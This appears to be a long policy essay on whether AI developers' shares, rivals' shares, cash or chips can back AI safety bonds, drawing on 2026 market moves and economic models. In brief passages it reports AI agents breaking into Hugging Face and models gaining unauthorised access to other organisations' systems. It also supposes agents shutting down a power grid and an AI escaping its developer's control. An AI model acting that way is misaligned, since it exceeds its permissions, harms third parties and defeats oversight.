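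Regulators might have avoided the problem by demanding better collateral when the companies' finances began to weaken. Mining Technology cites GAO's finding that in 2015 and 2016 they were reluctant to do so because they feared making things worse. That fear makes extra collateral hardest to demand when the beneficiary most needs it. According to the article, struggling companies could also self-bond through subsidiaries whose finances looked healthier, which is a good reason for the Basel rule to exclude related companies too.

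Self-bonding remains legal. GAO asked Congress to end it, but a 2024 bill to do so never got out of committee. As of February 2026, GAO had found no successor bill.

### Counting the same loss twice

When a developer backs a bond with its own shares, the pledge adds less to the penalty for a disaster than the shares' current value, because shareholders would lose money in a disaster even without the pledge. For example, a developer worth $1 trillion that pledges 5% of its shares adds less than $50 billion to the penalty.

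Suppose a disaster cuts the developer's value from $1 trillion to $200 billion. Without a pledge, the shareholders lose $800 billion. With the pledge, they also hand over 5% of what is left, or $10 billion, which raises their loss by 1.25% to $810 billion. They would have lost the other $40 billion of the pledge's supposed $50 billion value anyway.

The next table repeats the sum for each kind of call, with the same illustrative price falls as in the earlier example.

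| Kind of call | Developer's value afterwards | Shareholders' loss without a pledge | Extra loss from a 5% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach without harm | $900bn | $100bn | $45bn |
| Collapse | $400bn | $600bn | $20bn |
| Disaster | $200bn | $800bn | $10bn |

The extra penalty shrinks as the event gets worse. Pledged shares therefore work quite well as a penalty for a broken promise that has done no damage, but they add little to a developer's existing reasons to avoid a disaster. The same arithmetic applies if executives pledge their own shares. A chief executive who pledges $10 billion of shares has already lost $8 billion by the time a regulator calls the bond after the disaster.

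A developer could instead pledge $50 billion in cash, on top of any damages a court awards. If the developer survives the disaster, its shareholders lose the full $50 billion in addition to the fall in share price. If the disaster bankrupts the developer, its shareholders are left with nothing whether it pledged cash or shares, so neither pledge adds to their loss. But the victims still receive the cash, while pledged shares would be worthless to them.

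Shares are also weak compensation because creditors, including victims with a court judgment, are paid before shareholders. If the company can't afford the damages, the pledged shares should be worth close to nothing. If the shares are still worth a lot, the company can probably pay the damages in full, and victims could get the money by suing.

A bond of shares is still useful to victims when a settlement or a gap in the law lets shareholders keep value that the victims would otherwise have claimed. The law might not hold the developer liable. Victims would then have no judgment to collect, and the shares would be their only source of money. Lawsuits may also take years. PG&E's bankruptcy plan fixed what the company had to contribute before anyone had valued the claims. Shareholders then kept a company worth well over $10 billion, while the victims received less than their full awards.

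### The case for shares

Shares are attractive mainly because a developer can post them without giving up cash. Young companies often pay their staff partly in shares for the same reason. A $50 billion cash bond would take 38% of the $131 billion that thezvi counted at Anthropic, and a smaller developer might not have the money at all. If regulators insist on cash, they may favour the largest developers, or push developers to cut other spending, possibly including safety.

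A bond posted in shares also grows with the company. If a developer's value triples because its models have become far more capable, a pledge of 5% of its shares triples in value too, without any new negotiation. The damage the models could do has probably grown as well, so a fixed sum in cash would need regular increases. But the growth doesn't help much if the share price then falls by 80% in a disaster.

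Victims sometimes gain from being paid in the firm's shares. The PG&E trust made $2.9 billion by holding on to its shares, and the Manville trust's stake was eventually worth a great deal. Both trusts got their shares when the price was already low, but a beneficiary that accepts shares before a disaster is exposed to the fall as well as the recovery. People who have lost their homes are also badly placed to wait several years for a share price to rise, even if waiting is a good investment on average.

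The argument about cash is also weaker than it appears. If investors value 5% of a developer at $50 billion, the developer can sell them new shares for roughly that amount and post the proceeds in Treasury bills. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but the company would own the bills and earn interest on them unless a regulator called the bond. A sale that large would probably lower the share price, and the bankers would charge a fee. But in a disaster, investors who chose the risk would bear the fall in the share price, and the bond would still be worth $50 billion.

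A developer that refused might have a good reason, such as a temporary slump in the market. It might also doubt that anyone would pay $50 billion for the shares, in which case the regulator shouldn't value them at that price either.

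## Do shares in other AI companies fall at the same time?

A developer that can't pledge its own shares might offer shares in other AI companies instead. OpenAI, for example, could pledge shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. It could also pledge shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of its largest backers, or in its rival Anthropic. The Basel rule against a borrower's own securities would not exclude any of them, because none belongs to the same corporate group as OpenAI. An OpenAI bankruptcy would not automatically wipe out their shareholders either. But investors value all three partly on the hope that AI spending keeps growing, so the pledge would still carry general wrong-way risk.

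### The call for slower development

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development of its most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. AI shares fell around the world the following Monday.

News reports differ on the size of the fall, partly because some appeared before trading ended. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) gives intraday figures. The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) gives American closing prices, and finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) adds the Nasdaq 100's close.

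| Share or index | Fall reported during trading | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Philadelphia chip index | 6% | 5.9% |
| Micron (memory chips) | 6.7% | over 5% |
| AMD (Nvidia's main rival) | 5.6% | over 4% |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The headline of Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* contradicts the article's own figures, in which SoftBank's lowest price of the day was 13.2% below Friday's close.

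The wider market barely moved. The S&P 500 lost 0.48%, and some software shares rose by 4% to 7.4%. In Tokyo, the broad Topix index gained 0.74% on the day SoftBank lost more than a tenth of its value, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026). Analysts in Tokyo blamed SoftBank's fall on the news that OpenAI would not list its shares. So if OpenAI had pledged SoftBank shares as collateral, they would have lost value because of something its own chief executive said, which is close to specific wrong-way risk.

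Chip shares had another reason to fall, since the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% that day for the first time since 2023. But higher yields should have hurt software companies too, so the calls for a slowdown probably caused most of the difference between chips and the rest.

The fall in the chip index gives a rough idea of how far chip shares would drop in an actual slowdown. Some analysts did not expect one, including Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who told the Los Angeles Times for *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* that there would be no "material slowdown". If the calls for a slowdown raised investors' estimate of its probability by 10 percentage points, and this explains the whole 5.9% fall, investors expected an actual slowdown to take about 59% off chip shares. If the estimate rose by 20 points, the implied fall would be about 30%. Nobody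 measured the change in investors' beliefs, so these figures only illustrate that a small fall in share prices can reflect a small chance of a very large fall. After a disaster, governments might order the slowdown that company heads had only suggested in September.

### The fall of October and November

The market fell much further in the autumn. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, compares Nvidia with two broad indices from 6 October, when Nvidia's shares reached their all-time high, to 20 November. The table's last two columns show what would have happened to a $10 billion pledge, excluding selling costs.

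| Asset pledged on 6 October | Fall by 20 November | Value left of $10bn | Pledge needed for $10bn of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia shares | 47.5% | $5.25bn | $19.0bn |
| Fund tracking the Nasdaq Composite | 17.9% | $8.21bn | $12.2bn |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | 11.6% | $8.84bn | $11.3bn |

The loss is largest when measured from the record high, but a pledge of Nvidia shares made on 14 September, when they traded at about $211, would still have lost about 40% of its value by 20 November, when they closed at $125.53.

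Bomey blames declining confidence in AI spending, tighter credit and a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting, and Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day. Earlier that month, midterm voters had overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on building data centres. In The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026), a strategist at the Swiss bank Julius Baer also blames a shortage of available money and the Federal Reserve, which was keeping borrowing expensive.

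The scandal explains only part of Nvidia's fall. Mint's *Nvidia vs Anthropic shares* (2026) puts the drop since Huang's resignation was announced on 12 November at about 28%, which implies that the shares had already lost about 27% between 6 October and the announcement. Some of that earlier loss came after news of the scandal had broken. The fall continued even after Nvidia reported good results on 17 November, when it said that quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter.

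None of these causes involved an AI system hurting anyone. The autumn is also incomplete evidence about a collapse, because no frontier developer went bankrupt. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from new shareholders in the middle of the fall, according to CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price*. A slump bad enough to bankrupt a developer would probably push chip shares down further. However, the scandal and accounting investigation were specific to Nvidia, and another supplier's shares might have fallen less.

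The fall lasted over six weeks, so a beneficiary could have demanded top-ups along the way. To keep a $10 billion pledge of Nvidia shares at its original value, the developer would have had to add $4.75 billion by 20 November. CNA mentions a report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion around that time. The top-up would have used almost a quarter of that money, and a developer in this position might well be unable to pay it.

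### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic is a useful test because it is the first publicly traded company whose main business is developing frontier models. Before November 2026, its shares had no daily market price that a regulator could use to value them as collateral, and OpenAI's shares still have none.

| Date (2026) | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Price paid by the first public investors |
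| 19 November | $115.10 | Highest price on the first day of trading |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First close |
| 20 November | $88.91 | Close, down 8.5% |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price during trading |
| 3 December | $122.18 | Record during trading |

A Reuters report on CNA gives the offer price, the debut high, the low and the record. On 3 December Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* gave a slightly higher peak of $123.20. If a regulator had accepted the shares as collateral at their first closing price, they would have been worth 24% less at the low four trading days later and 26% more on 3 December.

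The shares sometimes moved with Nvidia's, but not always. Both fell sharply on 20 and 24 November (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes*), but the two groups moved in opposite directions on 25 November (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). A bond that mixed developers' and suppliers' shares would therefore have been somewhat steadier than a bond holding only one kind. But two weeks of prices can't show how the two would behave in a longer crisis.

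Some of the movement had little to do with AI. Employees and early investors became free to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and Mint suggests this may have contributed to the fall. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million the next day. Up to 303 million more are due to become free to sell on 15 December.

CNA's price and market value imply about 13.3 billion Anthropic shares, so a pledge of 5% of them would be about 670 million shares, more than twice the number that become free to sell in December. A beneficiary selling that many after a disaster would have to accept a large discount, whether Anthropic or a rival had pledged them.

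### How the companies finance each other

Shares in AI companies fall together partly because the companies own stakes in one another and buy from one another, an arrangement called circular financing. A chipmaker or a large cloud company buys shares in a developer, which spends much of the money on the investor's chips or data centres. The investor then reports both a valuable stake and higher sales.

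The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, discussed the practice in its June 2026 annual report. Fortune (2026) quotes its description of "a complex web of private arrangements" that links cloud companies, chipmakers and AI laboratories. The BIS warns that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing". The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) also quotes its concern about "the same asset being pledged multiple times".

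*The AI investment race*, a BIS research paper, models competition between AI companies. Using balance-sheet and deal data, it estimates that they are investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times where demand responds less to price. Its network analysis finds that trouble in one firm could spread to others through chains of financial exposures. The estimates are the individual researchers' own and depend on the model being roughly right about how the companies compete.

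The strength of the link varies a lot between companies. Suppose a chipmaker worth $3 trillion invests $10 billion in a developer, which then buys $8 billion of chips a year. If half of each sale is profit, close to Nvidia's recent margin, the purchases add $4 billion to annual profit. Investors who pay 20 times annual profit for the shares would value those purchases at $80 billion. If the developer failed, losing the stake and the sales would take $90 billion, or only 3%, off the chipmaker's value. The chipmaker's shares would be seriously at risk as collateral only if other customers cut their orders too.

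SoftBank is much more exposed to a single developer. Mint reported in September that SoftBank's investment in OpenAI would approach $65 billion by October, and that SoftBank was borrowing heavily. Suppose an investment company has assets of $200 billion, including a $65 billion stake in a developer, and owes $80 billion. Its shares should be worth about $120 billion. If a disaster cuts the value of that stake by 80%, the company loses $52 billion and its shares fall by 43%, to $68 billion. Without the debt, they would fall by 26%. If the developer had pledged the investment company's shares as collateral, it would in effect have pledged its own shares.

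SoftBank has also arranged a $10 billion loan linked to its OpenAI stake. If the stake secures that loan, the lender gets paid from it before SoftBank's shareholders do. The value of a safety bond made of SoftBank shares would then depend partly on an asset that the lender could take first, which resembles the BIS's concern about multiple pledges.

Debt can also keep the companies linked after spending stops. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the Swiss bank Swissquote told Reuters in September that leases, debt and electricity contracts remain even if the expected demand for computing power doesn't arrive. Suppliers' shares could then fall both because customers had stopped ordering and because some couldn't pay for earlier orders.

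### Would a disaster at one developer hurt its rivals?

The closest thing to a test so far is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July, the day chip shares fell 4.3%. The summary of The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) mentions volatile chip shares and high expectations, but not the break-in. Investors also had little reason to connect the attack with OpenAI, because OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were responsible.

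On 22 July, the first trading day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq fell, some chip shares rose, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies gained 1.52 points on a level above 52,000, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings* (2026). Investors were waiting for results from Alphabet and Tesla. The break-in did little damage, so this is better evidence about a breach without harm than about a harmful one. In that case, shares in other AI companies would probably have kept their value, and a regulator could have sold them at close to the market price.

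An industrial disaster can affect companies that didn't cause it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators paused new reactor licences for about a year. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and two years later Congress required American chemical plants to report the hazardous substances they held. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the American government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for every company, not only BP. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

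The cost to other companies depended heavily on the government's response. A reporting rule costs a chemical company a little each year, while a closed reactor earns nothing. If an AI regulator accepted a rival's shares as collateral, their value after a disaster would therefore depend partly on its own government's reaction. The regulator would also have the same conflict of interest as if it held the responsible developer's shares.

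A severe response seems more likely if people believe the same thing could happen at any developer. That belief would be reasonable for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Asianet Newsable, *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains*, 2026). If one developer's agents shut down a power grid, investors would have good reason to ask whether a rival's agents could do the same.

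The reaction may also be milder than after a nuclear accident. Germany could replace its reactors with other power stations, but companies that rely on AI may have no substitute except another developer's model, so some of the customers who leave would go to rivals. President Trump has said that the United States must stay ahead of China, which would make a long halt less likely. If a pause covered only the training of new models, developers would still earn money from current ones. This suggests that rivals' shares would fall less than the responsible developer's, though the industrial cases don't show by how much.

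Suppliers could do worse than rivals in a training pause, because a developer can keep selling its existing models while it stops ordering chips. Cybersecurity companies might do better than either. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta gained between 12% and 14% on 14 September, according to finanzen.at, and cybersecurity shares rose again on 28 September when OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, so their shares were right-way collateral on those two days. But a cyberattack that shut down a power grid might also mean their products had failed, and they could be among the companies sued.

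### Better than the developer's own shares

If a disaster cut a rival's shares by 40%, a $50 billion pledge of them would still be worth $30 billion. That is three times as much as the pledge of the developer's own shares in the earlier example, and the developer's extra penalty would be three times as large too. The rival would also owe the victims nothing, so they would have no claims on it that rank ahead of its shareholders' claims.

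But a developer rarely owns many shares in its rivals or suppliers. It would usually have to buy them, and it could spend the same money on Treasury bills and post those instead.

The exception is a developer that received such shares as part of a deal. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in stages that depend on OpenAI's purchases of AMD chips and on AMD's share price. OpenAI could pledge these rights without spending cash. In a collapse, OpenAI would stop buying chips and AMD's share price would probably fall, so any rights OpenAI had not yet earned would be worth nothing.

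## Could AI shares be worth more when the danger is greatest?

Trouble can also come from the AI industry's success. A developer might break a promise because it is close to winning an enormous market, or its models might become dangerous because they are improving so quickly. AI shares could then be expensive when a beneficiary needs the money, which would make them right-way collateral.

### A developer with more to win

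Suppose investors think a developer has a 25% chance of winning a market worth $4 trillion, so they value the company at $1 trillion. The developer has promised to let outside evaluators test each model for a month before release. Skipping the tests would raise its chance of winning to 26%, which is worth $40 billion, and a regulator would catch the breach half the time. If nothing else punishes the breach, the bond the developer forfeits when caught must be worth more than $80 billion to make cheating unprofitable.

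The table compares two bonds that start at the same value, 10% of the developer's shares and $100 billion in cash. The expected penalty is half the bond's value at the time of the breach.

| Developer's position | Value of developer | Gain from skipping tests | Expected penalty, shares | Expected penalty, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of a $4tn market | $1tn | $40bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| 25% chance of a $12tn market | $3tn | $120bn | $150bn | $50bn |
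| 5% chance of a $4tn market | $200bn | $40bn | $10bn | $50bn |

When the AI market triples in value, shares posted as collateral still deter the developer from cheating, but a fixed amount of cash no longer does. The temptation to cheat and the value of the shares both depend on the same prize, so the penalty grows with the temptation. This holds even if investors don't know about the prize, because a developer with a secret breakthrough knows that its shares are worth more than the market price and doesn't want to lose them.

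A developer that has fallen behind has just as much to gain from skipping the tests, but its shares are now worth too little for the threat of losing them to deter it. Studies of other industries suggest that danger can rise both when firms are doing well and when they are struggling. Injuries at American metal mines rose with metal prices, while the link between low profits and plane crashes seems to come from the smaller airlines. Forfeiting shares is therefore a reasonable penalty for a breach that causes no harm if the developer is in the lead, but a poor one if it is struggling.

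### Mission hedging

Charities face a similar choice when they invest their endowments. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, argues that a foundation fighting lung cancer might do well to own more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, and the foundation will have more money when it has more work to do. She calls this strategy mission hedging.

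In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, and then a shock changes both the amount of harmful activity and the price of the foundation's assets. The foundation spends whatever it has left on reducing the harm. For each dollar of endowment, moving a small part of the portfolio from asset k to asset j changes the foundation's expected success at the rate

Cov(U, r_j − r_k) + E[U] × E[r_j − r_k]

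Here r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets, and U is how much good an extra dollar does. The first term is a covariance, which is positive if asset j tends to return more than asset k when an extra dollar does more good. The second term is the ordinary reason to prefer the asset with the higher average return.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI safety. AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a dollar does two units of good if progress is fast and one unit if it is slow. If the foundation holds cash, it does 150 million units of good on average. Shares that gain 50% when progress is fast and lose 50% when it is slow have the same average return as cash, but they raise the average good done to 175 million units. If the gains and losses were reversed, the average would be 125 million.

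The argument therefore depends on whether AI shares rise with the danger. Some writers in the effective altruism movement have applied mission hedging to AI, but they disagree about whether it beats ordinary investing, partly because shares that follow AI progress closely are hard to find. AI shares can also fall while the AI business grows. By Bomey's figures, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, although the company's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year.

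Roth Tran is cautious about the strategy herself. She found little agreement on how large the costs and benefits are, and she told the American Economic Association (2019) that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations", meaning those that fight a particular harmful activity.

Mission hedging also works less well for a safety bond than for an endowment, because a foundation can sell its tobacco shares whenever it likes, while the beneficiary of a bond has to wait for a call. In a disaster, the call comes after the news has reached the market, so the beneficiary gets the price after the harm rather than the earlier high price. The table shows what would remain of a $10 billion pledge of a developer's shares if they rose and then fell, ignoring selling costs.

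| Rise before the disaster | Value after a 60% fall | Value after an 80% fall | Value after a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4bn | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| Price doubles | $8bn | $4bn | $1bn |
| Price triples | $12bn | $6bn | $1.5bn |
| Price rises fivefold | $20bn | $10bn | $2.5bn |

A regulator that ignored a rise in the share price before a disaster would underestimate the bond's value. But if the disaster cuts the price by 80%, the shares must first have risen fivefold for the bond to still be worth its original $10 billion. A developer whose models have become five times as valuable can probably also do more damage with them, so victims may need more than the original sum.

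A regulator could collect the gain by taking part of the bond before any harm occurs. For instance, the developer might have to hand over a tenth of the pledged shares whenever one of its models reached a stated level of hacking ability, and the regulator could sell them to pay for better defences at power companies. This would be mission hedging in Roth Tran's sense, because the money would arrive while it could still prevent harm. But the developer would lose the shares even if it had kept all its promises, so the bond would work partly as a tax on dangerous capabilities.

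In a collapse, share prices are low by definition. A supporter of mission hedging could reply that this matters less because progress slows when funding runs out. That is partly right, but existing models would be as dangerous as before, and a bankrupt company might no longer have the staff to guard their weights.

### When workers lose and AI owners gain

Someone who fears losing a job to AI could buy AI shares, which might rise if AI replaced many workers. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) points out that people now carry AI risk in both their investments and their careers, and that the two may partly offset each other.

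Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, works out how this motive could affect share prices. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. He warns that one of its later results, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The pricing part uses a standard equation from finance:

P = E[ β × (c′/c)^(−γ) × (P′ + D′) ]

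P is the price of a share today, and P′ and D′ are its price and dividend next year. The household spends c this year and c′ next year, β is a discount for waiting, and γ measures how much the household dislikes risk. The equation gives more weight to money that arrives when the household is poor.

The model's "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. With γ set to 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends more than triple.

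If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and no chance of killing everyone, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. By the same equations, AI shares would be worth about 2.35 times as much after a singularity as before it. A $10 billion pledge of AI shares would rise to $23.5 billion while ordinary households were getting poorer. On these assumptions, AI shares are clearly right-way collateral.

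The result depends mostly on the model's assumptions, however. Chen chose the jump in AI companies' share of dividends as an input, and no data can yet confirm it. The model also treats AI shares as one asset, whereas a safety bond might contain the shares of a single developer. If a rival's AI replaced the workers, the bond could lose value while the industry gained. Chen's mechanism also relies on some of the profits going to founders' private stakes and to companies that don't exist yet, which ordinary investors can't buy.

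There are early signs that AI's gains and losses are going to different people. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI is eliminating a net total of about 16,000 American jobs a month, with entry-level workers hit hardest. Baby boomers, about a fifth of the population, own 54% of American shares. Young workers who lose their jobs are unlikely to own enough AI shares to make up for the lost income, so a public fund that held some on their behalf could be valuable.

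A safety bond would not pay workers who lose their jobs to AI. A developer whose model does accountants' work well and cheaply has not necessarily broken a safety commitment or caused a disaster, and it is certainly not collapsing. Unless the bond is called, the developer keeps its pledged shares, including the gain in their value. A law could make mass unemployment grounds for a call, but a developer could not avoid that call by being careful, so the bond would work as a tax.

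Chen's paper suggests that a tax on AI owners could be useful. In its extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold but the household's share falls by 95%, so the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax would raise household consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. By the same arithmetic, a public fund that received 5% of the owners' consumption, with no waste, would turn the household's 50% loss into a 19% gain. In the milder case, where total consumption grows by half, the fund would reduce the household's loss from 25% to 18%.

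### Payment in a share of AI's value

In the LessWrong post *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, So8res (2023) applies a similar idea to extinction. An insurer could sell cover against the end of the world very cheaply, because nobody would be left to make a claim. So8res argues that developers should instead pay the people they endanger in advance, and pay more if they behave more recklessly. Part of the payment could be a fraction of whatever their technology earns.

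A fraction of AI's future value is worth nothing if everyone dies. The proposal still makes sense because the payment compensates people for being put at risk, and they would enjoy it in the futures where they survive. But the payment would not make developers more careful if they all handed over the same fraction.

Suppose a reckless plan has a 90% chance of earning a developer $10 trillion and a 10% chance of killing everyone, while a careful plan has a 99% chance of earning $8 trillion and a 1% chance of killing everyone. An owner who cares only about money compares expected earnings of $9 trillion and $7.92 trillion and chooses the reckless plan. If the developer must give away 20% of its earnings either way, the owner compares $7.2 trillion with $6.34 trillion and still chooses the reckless plan. The owner would choose the careful plan only if the developer had to give away a smaller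 fraction under it. If that fraction were 5%, the careful plan would leave the owner $7.52 trillion, compared with $7.2 trillion from the reckless plan.

Somebody would therefore have to measure how reckless each developer was, and So8res admits that the calculations would be difficult. It is unclear, for example, whether a developer should pay with all the value its AI creates, or only with the value that a safer company would not have created a little later. Some readers of the post also objected that a company could promise humanity a slightly larger share of an imaginary future without changing what it does today.

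A promise to share future profits could supplement a safety bond but can't replace one, because it pays out when AI succeeds, not when something has gone wrong and victims need money. If a developer's agents shut down a power grid next year, hospitals could not buy generators with a share of the developer's 2040 profits.

### What no collateral could cover

Extinction would leave no one to collect the collateral, and the share price might give little warning of it. In Chen's model, AI shares trade at 20.5 times their dividend, against 12.0 for other shares, even when one singularity in five kills everyone. A bond made of those shares could therefore look like excellent collateral to a regulator until extinction made it useless.

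Collateral would also fail if a developer, or an AI system that had escaped its control, became powerful enough to ignore governments. Shareholders depend on courts to enforce their claims on a company, so a regulator holding the developer's shares would have no way to make it pay, even if the company were worth more than ever. Cash or Treasury bills in a regulator's account would be safer from a disobedient developer, though they too would be worth little if the government had lost control.

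## Do AI chips and data centres keep their value?

Another company can use an AI chip after its owner goes bankrupt, so a developer could post chips, or the data centres that house them, instead of shares as a safety bond. No developer appears to have done this, but lenders have accepted chips as collateral for tens of billions of dollars of commercial loans. These lenders' experience is the best evidence of what a pledge of chips might be worth.

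### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion in March 2026. It set up a separate company, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, to borrow the money and own the chips. The customer is Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Meta's payments cover the interest and repay the loan by March 2032. If the payments stop, the lenders may take nearly everything the separate company owns and sell the chips or rent them to somebody else.

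The separate company keeps CoreWeave's other creditors away from the chips. In return, the lenders give up any claim on the rest of CoreWeave, which describes the loan as non-recourse. Moody's rated the loan A3, well within investment grade. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom*, an October Reuters report published by CNA, attributes the rating largely to Meta's payments, which lenders see as highly dependable, and the chips are only a fallback.

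CoreWeave took out two more chip-backed loans later in the year, one made in May, with terms set out in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and one announced in August (CoreWeave, 2026). The interest in the table is the margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans.

| Loan | Customer contracts | Can lenders also claim from CoreWeave? | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, $8.5bn | Meta, for the length of the loan | No | 2.25 points |
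| May, $3.1bn | Last as long as the loan | Yes | 4.50 points |
| August, $2.6bn | About three years, on a five-year loan | Yes | 5.50 points |

CoreWeave's guarantee did not make up for the absence of Meta, since both guaranteed loans had margins at least twice that of the March loan. Comparing the May and August loans gives a rough price for relying on the chips. In August the lenders accepted that most contracts would end about two years before the loan did, so they would depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for three-year-old chips. They charged one percentage point more than in May, or $26 million a year on the full loan. Part of the increase may reflect weaker customers or a more nervous market.

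The May loan also lets the lenders act before the borrower misses a payment. The borrower's income must be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, and serious trouble with an important customer contract can also count as a default. A regulator could copy these triggers for a safety bond.

### When the developer is the customer

Unlike CoreWeave, a developer that pledged its own chips would be both the company paying for them and the company whose failure the beneficiary feared. The closest commercial case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

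*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes xAI's debts from press reports. In June 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion at interest of up to 12.5%. The lenders gained the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of about 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. For the next cluster, Colossus 2, a separate company was to raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion from lenders, buy the chips and lease them to xAI for five years. If xAI failed, the rent would stop and the lenders would need to find another tenant.

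SpaceX's later borrowing relied less on the chips. In October 2026 it agreed a lease of about $40 billion for chips and related equipment with an entity managed by Apollo, an investment firm. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*, Musk credited the deal to SpaceX's investment-grade standing and its income from satellites and rocket launches.

Some evidence suggests that another company would rent a seized cluster. In May 2026 Anthropic, a direct rival, agreed to lease all of the original Colossus, which by then had more than 220,000 chips. The cluster mixed several types of chip, which made it inefficient for training Musk's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic could still use it to answer customers' queries. But Anthropic was severely short of computing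 power, and SpaceX was a solvent landlord that could keep the machines running.

A lender or regulator that seized a cluster might struggle to keep it running. Data-centre chips fail at about 9% a year, a figure McNulty traces to Meta's records of a 54-day training run, so a cluster of 200,000 would lose roughly 50 a day. McNulty argues that much of the knowledge needed to keep such a cluster working exists only in its engineers' heads. In a collapse they may already have left, and the lender or regulator would have to hire them back or pay another operator before it could collect any rent.

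### The dispute over chip life

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in August 2026 that the company's chips have a useful life of up to ten years. Tony Trzcinka of the asset manager Impax told Reuters that banks typically write off the cost over three to four years. The assumed life determines how much a lender thinks it could recover from used chips.

Nvidia points out that large cloud companies have extended the period over which they write off servers from three or four years to five or six. It also cites an estimate by Barkr, a firm that values AI collateral, that Nvidia's latest systems could be useful for nine to ten years. Andrew Chang of the rating agency S&P agreed that chips have so far lasted well beyond five years, but said that S&P still takes a conservative view of their value.

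Both sides could be right, because a chip may run for ten years and earn very little in the last five. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an old one eventually costs more to run than customers will pay to use it. Nvidia gains if lenders accept a longer life, since its customers can then borrow more to buy its chips, while lenders who are too cautious lose only some business.

One banker told Reuters that there is not yet enough data to lend confidently against the value of old chips. Nvidia hopes chips will develop a market like the one for leased aircraft. McNulty notes that aircraft have certified appraisers, standard maintenance records and a second-hand market dating from the 1970s. The rental index for Nvidia's H100 chip on Bloomberg terminals began only in 2024.

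### Rents and resale in 2026

For most of 2026, chips did much better than lenders had assumed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, reported that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for every chip Andreessen Horowitz tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined steadily over six years.

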